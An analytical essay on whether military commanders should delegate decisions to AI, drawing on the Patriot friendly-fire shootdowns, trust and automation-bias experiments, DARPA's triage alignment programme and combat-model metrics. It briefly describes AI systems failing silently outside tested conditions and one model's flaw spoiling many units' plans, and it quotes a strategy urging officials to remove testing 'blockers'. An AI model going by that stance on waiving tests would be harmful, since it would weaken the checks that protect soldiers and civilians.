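The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017. Within two weeks, crews had gone from near-total delegation to almost none, partly because the automatic mode gave operators few ways to intervene short of switching it off. This happened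 even though Patriot had a good record against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success.

The probability of such a shootdown also depends on what people count. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18 percent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. By the standard's example figures, the first rate is "frequent" and the second is "remote". A hazard that kills would be a high risk at the first rate and a serious risk at the second, and a different official would sign to accept each.

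Investigators found several causes for the accidents. The Defense Science Board criticized the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, the poor links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. Ding (2024) traces the accidents to software design choices made long before the war. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. In the F/A-18 case, however, an Army board advised a general to reprimand the officer who had given the "ready" order. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's public summary names an official who had accepted the risk of using the automatic mode among so many friendly aircraft.

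### Responsibility and blame

Commanders remain responsible for what they delegate, whether to a machine or a person. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, compares them to a ship's captain, whom the US Navy will relieve of command after a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants officers to treat AI agents as subordinates, but agrees that commanders must take responsibility for every risk.

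This alone is a poor reason to refuse to delegate, because commanders already answer for thousands of decisions by tired young soldiers. Under international criminal law, commanders are liable for subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so a commander who checked the test results and set sensible limits probably has little to fear from that rule. A commander who ignored warnings could still face charges for the attack itself.

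An officer's career can end over much less than a conviction, though. A subordinate who makes a mistake takes some of the blame, but when a machine makes one, the officer who switched it on may take nearly all of it. This could stop an officer from using a better system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people get 10 in every 100 decisions wrong and a machine gets 4 wrong, but superiors blame the officer three times as heavily for a delegated error. The officer would take 10 × 1 = 10 units of blame for leaving the decisions to people and 4 × 3 = 12 for delegating them, and so declines to delegate, even though doing so would have cut errors by 60 percent.

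The officer would delegate if the heightened blame for each machine error were less than 2.5 times the normal amount. Superiors could reduce that blame by having a more senior official formally accept the machine's known error rate. They could also blame officers for the six errors that the machine would have avoided. An extra third of a unit of blame for each would raise the total for refusing to 12, the same as for delegating. But superiors can identify those errors only if someone runs both methods on the same cases.

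The multiplier of three is a guess, because nobody has measured well how armed forces assign this blame. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, predicts that leaders who follow a machine into a failed war will face anything from censure to removal, but this is not a finding. The Patriot reprimand fits the example, but it is a single case.

Some officers also object to delegation because they believe software cannot judge intent or context. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorized his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He concludes that people should keep lethal decisions in close ground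 combat because software lacks this judgment. But his own judgment failed even with good information and experienced soldiers, and he grants that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. His account supports the claim that a person can take responsibility for a mistake more strongly than the claim that a person will make fewer mistakes than software.

### Conditions nobody tested

An officer may also decline because the machine's 4 percent error rate comes from tests. Suppose it errs in 4 percent of cases that resemble the tests and 30 percent of those that don't. If a quarter of real cases don't resemble the tests, it will get 10.5 percent wrong overall, slightly more than people do. An officer who suspected this would be right to refuse, regardless of who would be blamed for errors.

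The best-supported reason for caution is that a system may perform worse in conditions it was not built for. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse over Russia or Germany and give no warning. The Patriot missile system's software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but it had a similar problem when the Army took logic designed for a nuclear war in space and used it in skies full of friendly aircraft.

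AI can also fail in ways that make ordinary judgments of competence unreliable. Nichols cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An officer can usually assume that a captain who plans a river crossing well can also read a timetable, but someone has to test a model on both tasks.

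People also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, but they notice that something is strange and ask for help more often than AI systems do. Commanders can partly make up for this difference by using a system only in conditions where testers have tried it, though someone still has to notice when those conditions change.

### Answers without reasons

Modern AI systems learn their rules from data, so even their designers may not be able to explain a particular output. An officer can ask a subordinate why they chose a particular building and judge the answer, but a language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its result.

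Filler replies that it is also hard to see how people under stress reach decisions, and that software can leave a much better record of the options considered and rejected. That record helps investigators, but people must still decide who should answer for the result. Filler thinks predictability matters more to the commander, and would sometimes prefer a simpler system to a cleverer one that nobody understands.

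The need for an explanation depends on how quickly errors show. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) notes that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Few pilots need to understand the computer's calculations to trust it, because there have been a great many launches and everyone can see when one goes wrong. After a strike, however, nobody may ever establish who was in the building. A commander has little to go on except the reasons given for choosing the target, and can fairly refuse a target that comes without an explanation.

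### One flaw, many errors

A flaw in a widely used model can spoil many plans on the same day, whereas a staff officer who misreads a map spoils only one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 units each make one decision a day and each gets it wrong 4 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, about four units are wrong on a typical day, and ten or more are wrong on fewer than one day in a hundred. If they share a model that fails everywhere at once, all 100 units are wrong on about four days in a hundred, and none are wrong on the other days. Both cases average four errors a day, but an army can cope with four bad decisions in a day much more easily than with a hundred.

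The safety grid rates any death as catastrophic, so a hazard that could kill one person gets the same severity rating as one that could kill hundreds.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that shared models give headquarters the same blind spots, which an enemy could exploit. Human staffs share errors too, since they read the same intelligence and learn the same doctrine. In practice, models rarely fail everywhere at once, and one repair can fix every copy. The objection is therefore strongest against using a single model across a whole force, and weaker against a trial in one brigade. A service could also keep a different model, or a human staff, to check the first model.

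### Escalation

A machine's mistake can provoke a response before anyone realises it was a mistake. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* recounts that two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The battery did not shoot, but the F-16's pilot took it for an enemy battery and fired on it. Both sides belonged to the same coalition and could talk afterwards, but two hostile governments might not.

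Software that predicts an enemy's intentions creates a separate risk of escalation. Filler argues that if it forecasts an attack with high confidence, leaders may feel compelled by it to strike first, when uncertainty would have held them back. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) lists escalation among the risks at its highest level of autonomy, where people have no part in the moment of action. Neither claim is based on measurements, and the telegraph, the radio and the long-range missile also shortened the time for decisions. The risk of escalation is a good reason to keep people in charge of war warnings and cross-border strikes, but it matters much less for software that plans a supply route.

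### Losing the skill to take over

A staff that stops making a kind of decision may lose the ability to make it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry most that commanders will lose the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, which develops through practice.

Hawley recounts that after 1991 the Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot missile crews, although automation often increases the need for training. Operators have less to do from moment to moment, but they must understand the system well enough to step in during a rare emergency. He concludes that a poorly trained crew in effect turns an automated system into a fully automatic one. Simulators help, but crews can't easily rehearse situations that nobody has thought of.

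The Army chose to cut experience and training, however, and another service could use the time it saves to practice without the machine. Skill loss is also a weak explanation for why officers hesitate today, because it builds up over years and mostly harms later commanders. But it does make delegation harder to reverse, which is a good reason for a service to keep some staffs working by hand.

### How reluctant officers really are

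There is little published evidence that senior officers are reluctant to delegate decisions to AI. Most of it comes from officers taking courses, and little comes from generals and admirals who have had to decide whether to sign for the risk. Lushenko, who ran a survey experiment at two American war colleges in 2023, found almost no earlier systematic research on what soldiers think of AI in high-level decisions.

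*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen) surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025, most of them with ten to fifteen years of service. The officers seemed willing to accept AI under certain conditions. They strongly supported using it for demanding military tasks if people stayed involved in the decisions, and many thought that responsibility for lethal force should always lie with a human. Many would trust an AI-generated picture of the battlefield, but only after thorough testing. By autumn 2025, most wanted to use AI as widely as possible, and some argued that limits would only give the enemy an advantage.

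In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) used interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and others, and identified technical limits and legal accountability as obstacles. Such interviews show which worries people mention, but not how often those worries stop commanders from delegating.

American forces already use AI for desk work. Nichols reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, reached 1.5 million users in six months. But an officer who drafts memos with a chatbot may still refuse to let it choose a target. To measure reluctance properly, researchers would need records of when commanders were offered the chance to delegate a decision to AI, which offers they turned down, and why, but armed forces don't publish these records.

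### The case for moving faster

In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law, which could in principle include a safety standard. Officials must report how fast they deploy AI, and exercises that make no serious use of it may lose funding.

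The argument has some force, because delay also harms people. On the illustrative figures, people make six avoidable errors in every 100 decisions left to them while testing continues. Filler argues on moral grounds that a commander who rejects a more precise system because it is less proven has accepted avoidable harm in order to feel safe. In some cases, people are also too slow. Hawley criticizes Patriot but still wants a high level of automation against a mass missile attack.

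But Hegseth's comparison depends on how much harm delay causes and how much harm error causes, and the strategy quantifies neither. Rushing can also cause delay. The Army embraced Patriot's automatic mode without preparing its crews, and then lost the authority to fire at all. The strategy doesn't fix the officer's incentives either. It makes refusing harder, since superiors will measure how fast units adopt AI, but it includes no commitment to share the blame after a bad strike. An officer facing both pressures might approve the system and then avoid relying on it.

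Other critics of caution argue that human approval protects people less than it seems to. Kahn thinks that having a person in the loop gives a false sense of security, and expects armed forces to write rules of responsibility for AI accidents as they have for ships that run aground. Balis and O'Neill, in *Trust in AI*, argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough to win acceptance for military AI. ARI agrees that supervision tends to become rubber-stamping, but concludes that the law should guarantee people at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. That minimum, which would have exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders, would prevent only the fastest approvals.

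A weak check can still catch some errors, so weakness alone is not enough reason to remove it. The standby rule introduced after the Tornado was shot down was a human check, and it failed because a single command, "ready", both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. A separate command to fire might have saved the F/A-18's pilot. It would also have delayed the response to a real missile by seconds, and someone would have had to accept the risk of that delay instead.

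## Experiments on trust and willingness to delegate

A human check improves a machine's decisions only if the person doing it can tell good advice from bad. People can make two opposite errors, either of which can be deadly. Automation bias is following a machine's bad advice against the evidence, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The Patriot crews of 2003 made an error close to automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the American cruiser USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner as a case of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but a crew under extreme stress overrode it.

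### Measuring both errors at once

To measure both errors in one experiment, researchers need a task with a known right answer and advice whose quality they control. Each participant answers alone, hears the advice and then answers again, which gives four possible results.

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

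Trust in an AI is well placed when people usually follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. A survey that only asks people how much they trust AI can't show this, because someone who follows all advice and someone who follows only good advice may both report high trust.

The participant's first answer also matters, because advice tests trust only when it contradicts that answer. If a participant has already identified an aircraft correctly and the machine agrees, keeping the answer doesn't show whether the participant trusts the machine.

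### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran an experiment of this kind in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it in return for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had been to university.

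Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They began with five untimed practice rounds and saw after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to decide, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

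Each time a participant gave a first answer, a supposed team member offered an identification. The researchers presented this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, for a total of eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

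According to the paper's summary tables, cadets changed their answers after 14 percent of the advice they received, compared with 23 percent for the public. The discussion of the results gives about half those rates, 6.5 and 11.6 percent, without explaining the difference. By the lower figures, cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. They switched about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one. Neither distinction made much difference to the public's switching rate.

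Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of quality. That is a good habit, but it could not help anyone in this experiment because the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. In military service, too, the usefulness of such a label depends on the quality of the testing.

The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and accuracy in practice. The difference is statistically clear, although the cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes.

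Cadets were therefore harder to mislead, but it is less clear why. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this difference, and it showed no separate effect of practice accuracy, but the two groups differed a great deal. The surveys were also three years apart, with ChatGPT released in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI, and that the average person's knowledge has probably changed little. They think West Point's training is a likely cause but accept that they have not proved it.

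The results on algorithm aversion are much weaker. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds with advice, and the public in 45.1 percent. It concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But those counts look too large. Cadets received AI advice in 516 easier rounds, and it was right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 of these as aversion. A cadet could reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer, and even guessing every time would have produced a wrong first answer in only about 129 of the 258 rounds. The count must therefore include many rounds in which cadets were right from the start and kept their answer.

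The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on bad advice. Participants had no chance to make the other error, failing to act because the machine gave no warning. An officer who sees only the twenty launchers that a filter has selected is at risk of making this second error.

### Knowledge, stakes and rank

The public sample came from a larger survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 percent among those with the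 most.

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve by the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough about AI to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. This is plausible, but the curve shows only how often people switched. Since about half of the advice was right, the most knowledgeable people may have resisted only the bad advice, or they may have ignored good advice as well. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully, so there were few real experts. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it can't show how a course on AI would change an officer's behavior. Still, an army that gives everyone a one-day introduction to AI should probably check whether it makes staff better judges of AI or merely more willing to use it.

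Stakes also seem to matter. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

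This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because the participants were military and were deciding whether to attack. It also counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But preferring human intelligence is a mistake only if the machine's intelligence is at least as good, and a strike decision has no known correct answer to check against, as identifying an aircraft from its silhouette does. Someone who hesitates to kill civilians based on a new system's output may be judging well. For the same reason, explanations that make people approve more strikes aren't necessarily an improvement. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

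The main evidence on senior officers is Lushenko's war college experiment of October 2023, which nearly a hundred officers completed. Each officer rated their trust in nine hypothetical AI systems used in a large war against a comparable power. The systems varied at random in nine respects, including purpose, precision, autonomy, casualties and regulation, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

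On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted systems that people operated entirely by hand less, so more human control did not always raise trust. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, cutting trust to 0.47 at the highest toll. International or American regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same system made no difference.

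Lushenko extended the survey in November 2023 to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. West Point's cadets look more cautious. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while clearly more of the matched public agreed than disagreed. The two surveys asked different cadets different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to generalise about young officers.

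Neither of Lushenko's samples represents the American forces. The officers also learned in advance how many civilians each system would kill and how many soldiers it would save. A real commander has only estimates of those numbers, and the estimates may come from the system itself. The scenario described an army adopting a new technology for purposes such as strikes or intelligence collection. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but they are better evidence about trust in equipment than about whether a general would take a machine's advice on starting a war.

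### DARPA's In the Moment programme

In these experiments, people trusted advisers more when they believed them to be accurate. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, is instead testing whether people delegate more readily to a machine that shares their priorities. Its In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree, starting with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

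The researchers first measure a medic's priorities with scenarios in which each answer reflects a different one. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, and the thief's injuries are worse. A medic who treats the other person first is giving weight to moral merit. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured four priorities:

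- merit: how far patients' moral responsibility for the situation affects who comes first
- affiliation: how far medics favour members of their own unit
- personal safety: how far medics protect themselves when triage becomes dangerous
- search or stay: whether medics look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have

An algorithm then makes decisions to fit the medic's profile. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's method, in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each priority and a separate calculation picks the option closest to the person's profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) sets out the method and represents the profile as values between 0 and 1.

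Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medic scores 0.8 on merit. The language model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 on merit and treating the other person first at 0.9. The first rating is 0.7 away from the medic's score and the second is 0.1 away, so the algorithm chooses to treat the other person first. For a medic who scores 0.2, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the algorithm chooses to treat the thief first. With several priorities, the algorithm combines the distances. The language model only rates the options and the algorithm chooses between them, so an investigator could read the ratings and see why one option won.

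The researchers next calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely the algorithm's decisions match a person's. DARPA (2022) planned to give an algorithm the same scenarios as a group of trusted people and see where its answers fell within the spread of theirs. In the later work with medics, the score compares one medic's answers with the algorithm's decisions. *Steerable Pluralism* uses a simpler measure, the percentage of scenarios in which the algorithm picks the option closest to its target profile. None of these scores measures whether patients survive.

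Finally, medics read the decisions of several decision-makers, some closely aligned with them and others not. They rate how much they trust each one and say which they would delegate to. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, describes a British trial in October 2025 in which participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only after the exercise that it was an AI. Hiding this lets researchers measure the effect of shared priorities separately from any liking or dislike of machines. It also makes the trial less realistic, because medics in service would know they were delegating to an AI, and the Israeli experiments suggest that knowing can change the decision.

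### What the medics chose

McVay and colleagues report results from 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. The aligned algorithms matched their targets better than an unadjusted one on all four priorities. Medics trusted an algorithm more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak. At about 0.22, it means that similarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust (0.22 squared).

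The effect of alignment looks larger in the medics' choices. When they had to choose between an aligned algorithm and the unadjusted one, those willing to delegate picked the aligned one 85 percent of the time. This is compatible with a small difference in trust, which can settle a choice between two similar candidates. Someone can consistently prefer one algorithm and still be reluctant to delegate to either.

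The 85 percent figure is easy to misread because the programme also had 85 percent as a goal. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the goal for the second phase as raising the preference for aligned systems over unadjusted ones from 60 to 85 percent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes this as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be a far larger achievement, and McVay and colleagues' comparison does not show it. The choice they describe was between two algorithms, so it does not show how often medics would choose either one over a trusted colleague or over deciding for themselves.

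The researchers also put participants through a less scripted triage exercise in virtual reality. The priorities measured by the questionnaire predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat. This suggests that the questionnaire measures something about how people behave as well as how they answer questions, which supports the first step of the method.

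The British trial took place at Colchester and Brize Norton. It measured merit and affiliation, and also how long a patient might live and with what quality of life. Participants worked through scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality, and the "medic" they reviewed was either aligned with them or misaligned. Dstl's account from March 2026 describes the method but gives no results, so the trial can't yet confirm the American findings.

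DARPA (2023) intended the programme's second phase to cover triage after mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 instead covers cyber security and aims at delegation with no human in the loop. A network's defenders have to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping the system running. If they suspect that an intruder has entered a supply network, for example, they can disconnect it, which protects the data but stops units from ordering ammunition. Commanders could reasonably disagree about whether to do this, and an attack may leave no time to ask them, so the case for recording their priorities in advance is stronger than in triage. However, McVay and colleagues' results are all from triage, and a medic's attitude to merit is weak evidence of how a commander would weigh secrecy against supply.

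### When more trust is an improvement

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to a machine must weigh how closely its values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are available to it. In the Moment mainly varies how closely values match. A triage algorithm might share a medic's priorities exactly but misread a chest wound, and the medic would still recognise those priorities in its other choices.

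The priorities can also be wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A medic who favours members of their own unit may prefer an algorithm that does the same, but the army should not want that preference carried out faster and on a larger scale. DARPA's method could help because it makes such priorities visible. A service could then limit which ones an algorithm may copy, though someone senior would have to decide whose priorities count.

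Even when everyone agrees on the goal, the right amount of trust in a machine depends on how accurate it is. Suppose a reviewer overrules half of a machine's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, on a task with two possible answers. If the machine is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer misses 150 of those errors and adds 70 new ones, which lowers the total from 300 to 220. If the machine is wrong in only 100 cases, the reviewer misses 50 errors and adds 90, which raises the total from 100 to 140. This reviewer reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about one time in six.

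These numbers are invented and give every error equal weight. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is much worse than letting an enemy one pass, a reviewer who overrules the machine too often may still be useful, as long as the extra mistakes are the less serious kind. But the example shows why a service can't set a general target for trust. It needs to know how often its officers accept good advice, how often they reject bad advice, and how often the machine is wrong in the conditions where they will use it.

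This also limits what the aircraft experiments can show about service use. The advice in them was wrong about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly field a system that inaccurate. A good system makes few errors, so its users get little practice at spotting them and may stop looking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. The West Point result may therefore understate how often the same cadets would follow a reliable tool's rare bad advice after months of using it.

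Results from cadets and medics also may not apply to generals. A cadet who misjudges a picture loses nothing, whereas a general may refuse a better system for fear of extra blame. Generals usually read test reports and decide whether a whole force may use a system, rather than judging one piece of advice in seven seconds, and their orders then shape what everyone below them does. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation instructs staff, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a biased operator. An experiment on individuals would not detect this kind of fault.

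People who say they would delegate a decision may not do so in practice. The medics answered questions about simulated patients, and Lushenko's officers rated hypothetical systems. A stronger test would let commanders in a live exercise hand over a real task, and record whether they did and whether they later took it back. Exercise staff could also plant known errors in the tool's advice, at a realistic rate, and count how many the officers caught and how much good advice they rejected. This would work for identifying aircraft or checking travel times. It would be much harder for choosing a course of action, because the staff would first need a way to know which plan was better.

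## How models and simulations can measure an advantage

Analysts can test which of two plans is better by running both through a model of the battle and comparing the results. The answer depends on which results they count and what they assumed when they built the model.

Few of these comparisons are public. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, found little published testing of software that automates the whole planning process, because armed forces keep the systems secret and companies protect their designs. Two of the three researchers work for South Korean defence bodies, so the shortage extends beyond the United States.

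### Process, decision quality and outcome

Analysts can measure a way of making decisions at three levels.

| Level | Typical measures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Time to decide, number of options | Whether the decision was any good |
| Decision quality | Share of plans that are feasible, errors, calibration | Whether a better decision changed the result |
| Outcome | Mission success, losses, civilian harm, rare disasters | How much of the result was luck |

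Process measures are the easiest to collect, since many only require timing and counting. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on teams of people and machines in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* and found no agreed set of measures. One possible measure is fan-out, the number of machines that one person can handle at once. If each drone takes up a quarter of an operator's time, the fan-out is four. But an operator could also reach four by approving whatever the drones propose.

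Process figures are also easy to inflate. In November 2025, two groups of students at the US Army's staff college used AI to wargame nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished one or two turns each. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students at the college, puts the gain at a factor of five. But the groups using AI averaged 4.5 turns each, about two to four and a half times as many as the others. The article also counts the nine turns as the equivalent of 900, because the AI calculated many possible results within each one. The students still made only nine sets of decisions. Calculating more results for the same move gives a better estimate of how that move might turn out, but doesn't show what a different move would have done.

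To measure decision quality, someone has to judge a plan before anyone knows how it turned out. A plan is feasible if the force has the fuel, ammunition, time and roads to carry it out, and experienced officers can usually check this in advance. The US Air Force's DASH experiments, for example, compared people and software on the share of workable plans as well as on speed.

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. Suppose software identifies 100 vehicles as missile launchers, each with 90 percent confidence, but only 70 are launchers. A commander who trusts the stated confidence will expect 10 mistakes when there are 30. Analysts can score this by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averaging over all the cases, so a lower score is better. Here the score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If the software had stated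 70 percent each time, it would have scored 0.21 with the same mistakes.

Outcomes matter most, but luck affects them heavily, and some are hard to count. For example, Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that assessments should cover how well a side can control escalation, which has no simple tally. Averages can also hide rare disasters, such as a shared model failing in every unit on the same day.

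Producing more plans faster can make decisions worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff working by hand produces three plans, each with a 90 percent chance of being feasible, while software produces twelve in a fraction of the time, each with a 60 percent chance. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the infeasible plans, and the commander picks at random from the rest. The chance of picking an infeasible plan is 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2 percent, by hand and 0.08 ÷ 0.68, or about 12 percent, with the software. The software gives the staff four times as many plans and saves hours, but it makes the commander more than five times as likely to order something the force can't do. The risk would be higher still if the reviewers also had less time and caught fewer infeasible plans.

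Better decisions may not improve the outcome. A brigade that decides two hours sooner gains nothing if it still has to wait for the same fuel convoy. A better plan makes little difference to a force that outnumbers its enemy ten to one, and it may not save the smaller force.

### A worked example with Lanchester's equations

A simple model of combat can show how time saved in a headquarters might affect losses. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it in 1914. It treats a battle as two sides wearing each other down:

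dB/dt = −r × R

dR/dt = −b × B

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting. Each Blue unit destroys b Red units a minute, and each Red unit destroys r Blue units a minute. The equations imply that bB² − rR² stays constant during the battle, because both terms fall at the same rate. Blue wins if this quantity is positive, and Red wins if it is negative. Because the model squares the number of units but not their effectiveness, doubling a side's units helps it as much as quadrupling the rate at which each unit destroys the enemy.

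Suppose each side starts with 100 units and each unit destroys 0.01 enemy units a minute. The quantity is then zero, so neither side wins. Both sides halve about every 69 minutes until almost nothing is left.

Now suppose AI helps Blue's headquarters to decide sooner, and Blue fires for ten minutes before Red can reply. In that time Blue destroys 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 10 units, so Red enters the fight with 90. Blue then wins with √(100² − 90²) = √1,900, or about 44 units left, whereas without the head start both sides would have been destroyed.

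But haste may make Blue worse at fighting, for instance because its guns fire at poorly chosen targets. If Blue's effectiveness falls by 20 percent, to 0.008, Blue destroys only eight units during the head start and Red enters the fight with 92. Blue's side of the calculation is now 0.008 × 100² = 80 and Red's is 0.01 × 92² = 84.6, so Red wins with about 22 units left. Blue benefits from the ten-minute head start only if haste reduces its effectiveness by less than about 16 percent.

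These figures depend heavily on the model. Even a one-minute head start would leave Blue with 14 survivors, because any advantage decides a battle between perfectly matched sides. Real forces are rarely so well matched, and they usually withdraw long before the last unit dies. The equations also assume that every unit can see and hit any enemy, and moves on to a new target as soon as it destroys the old one. If both sides instead fire blindly into an area, each side's losses also depend on how many units it has left. With the same initial rate of loss, the ten-minute head start then leaves Blue with about 10 units instead of 44, and break-even falls from 16 percent to about 9 percent.

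The model also leaves out terrain, supplies, surprise and fear. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, quotes South African researchers who found "serious doubts" about applying Lanchester's theories to real battles. The example is still useful for deciding what to measure. To know whether a planning tool helps, an army needs to find out how many minutes the tool saves, whether the force can start fighting that much sooner, and how much worse the faster decisions are. The minutes alone are not enough, because the same time saving can accompany either a victory with 44 survivors or a defeat.

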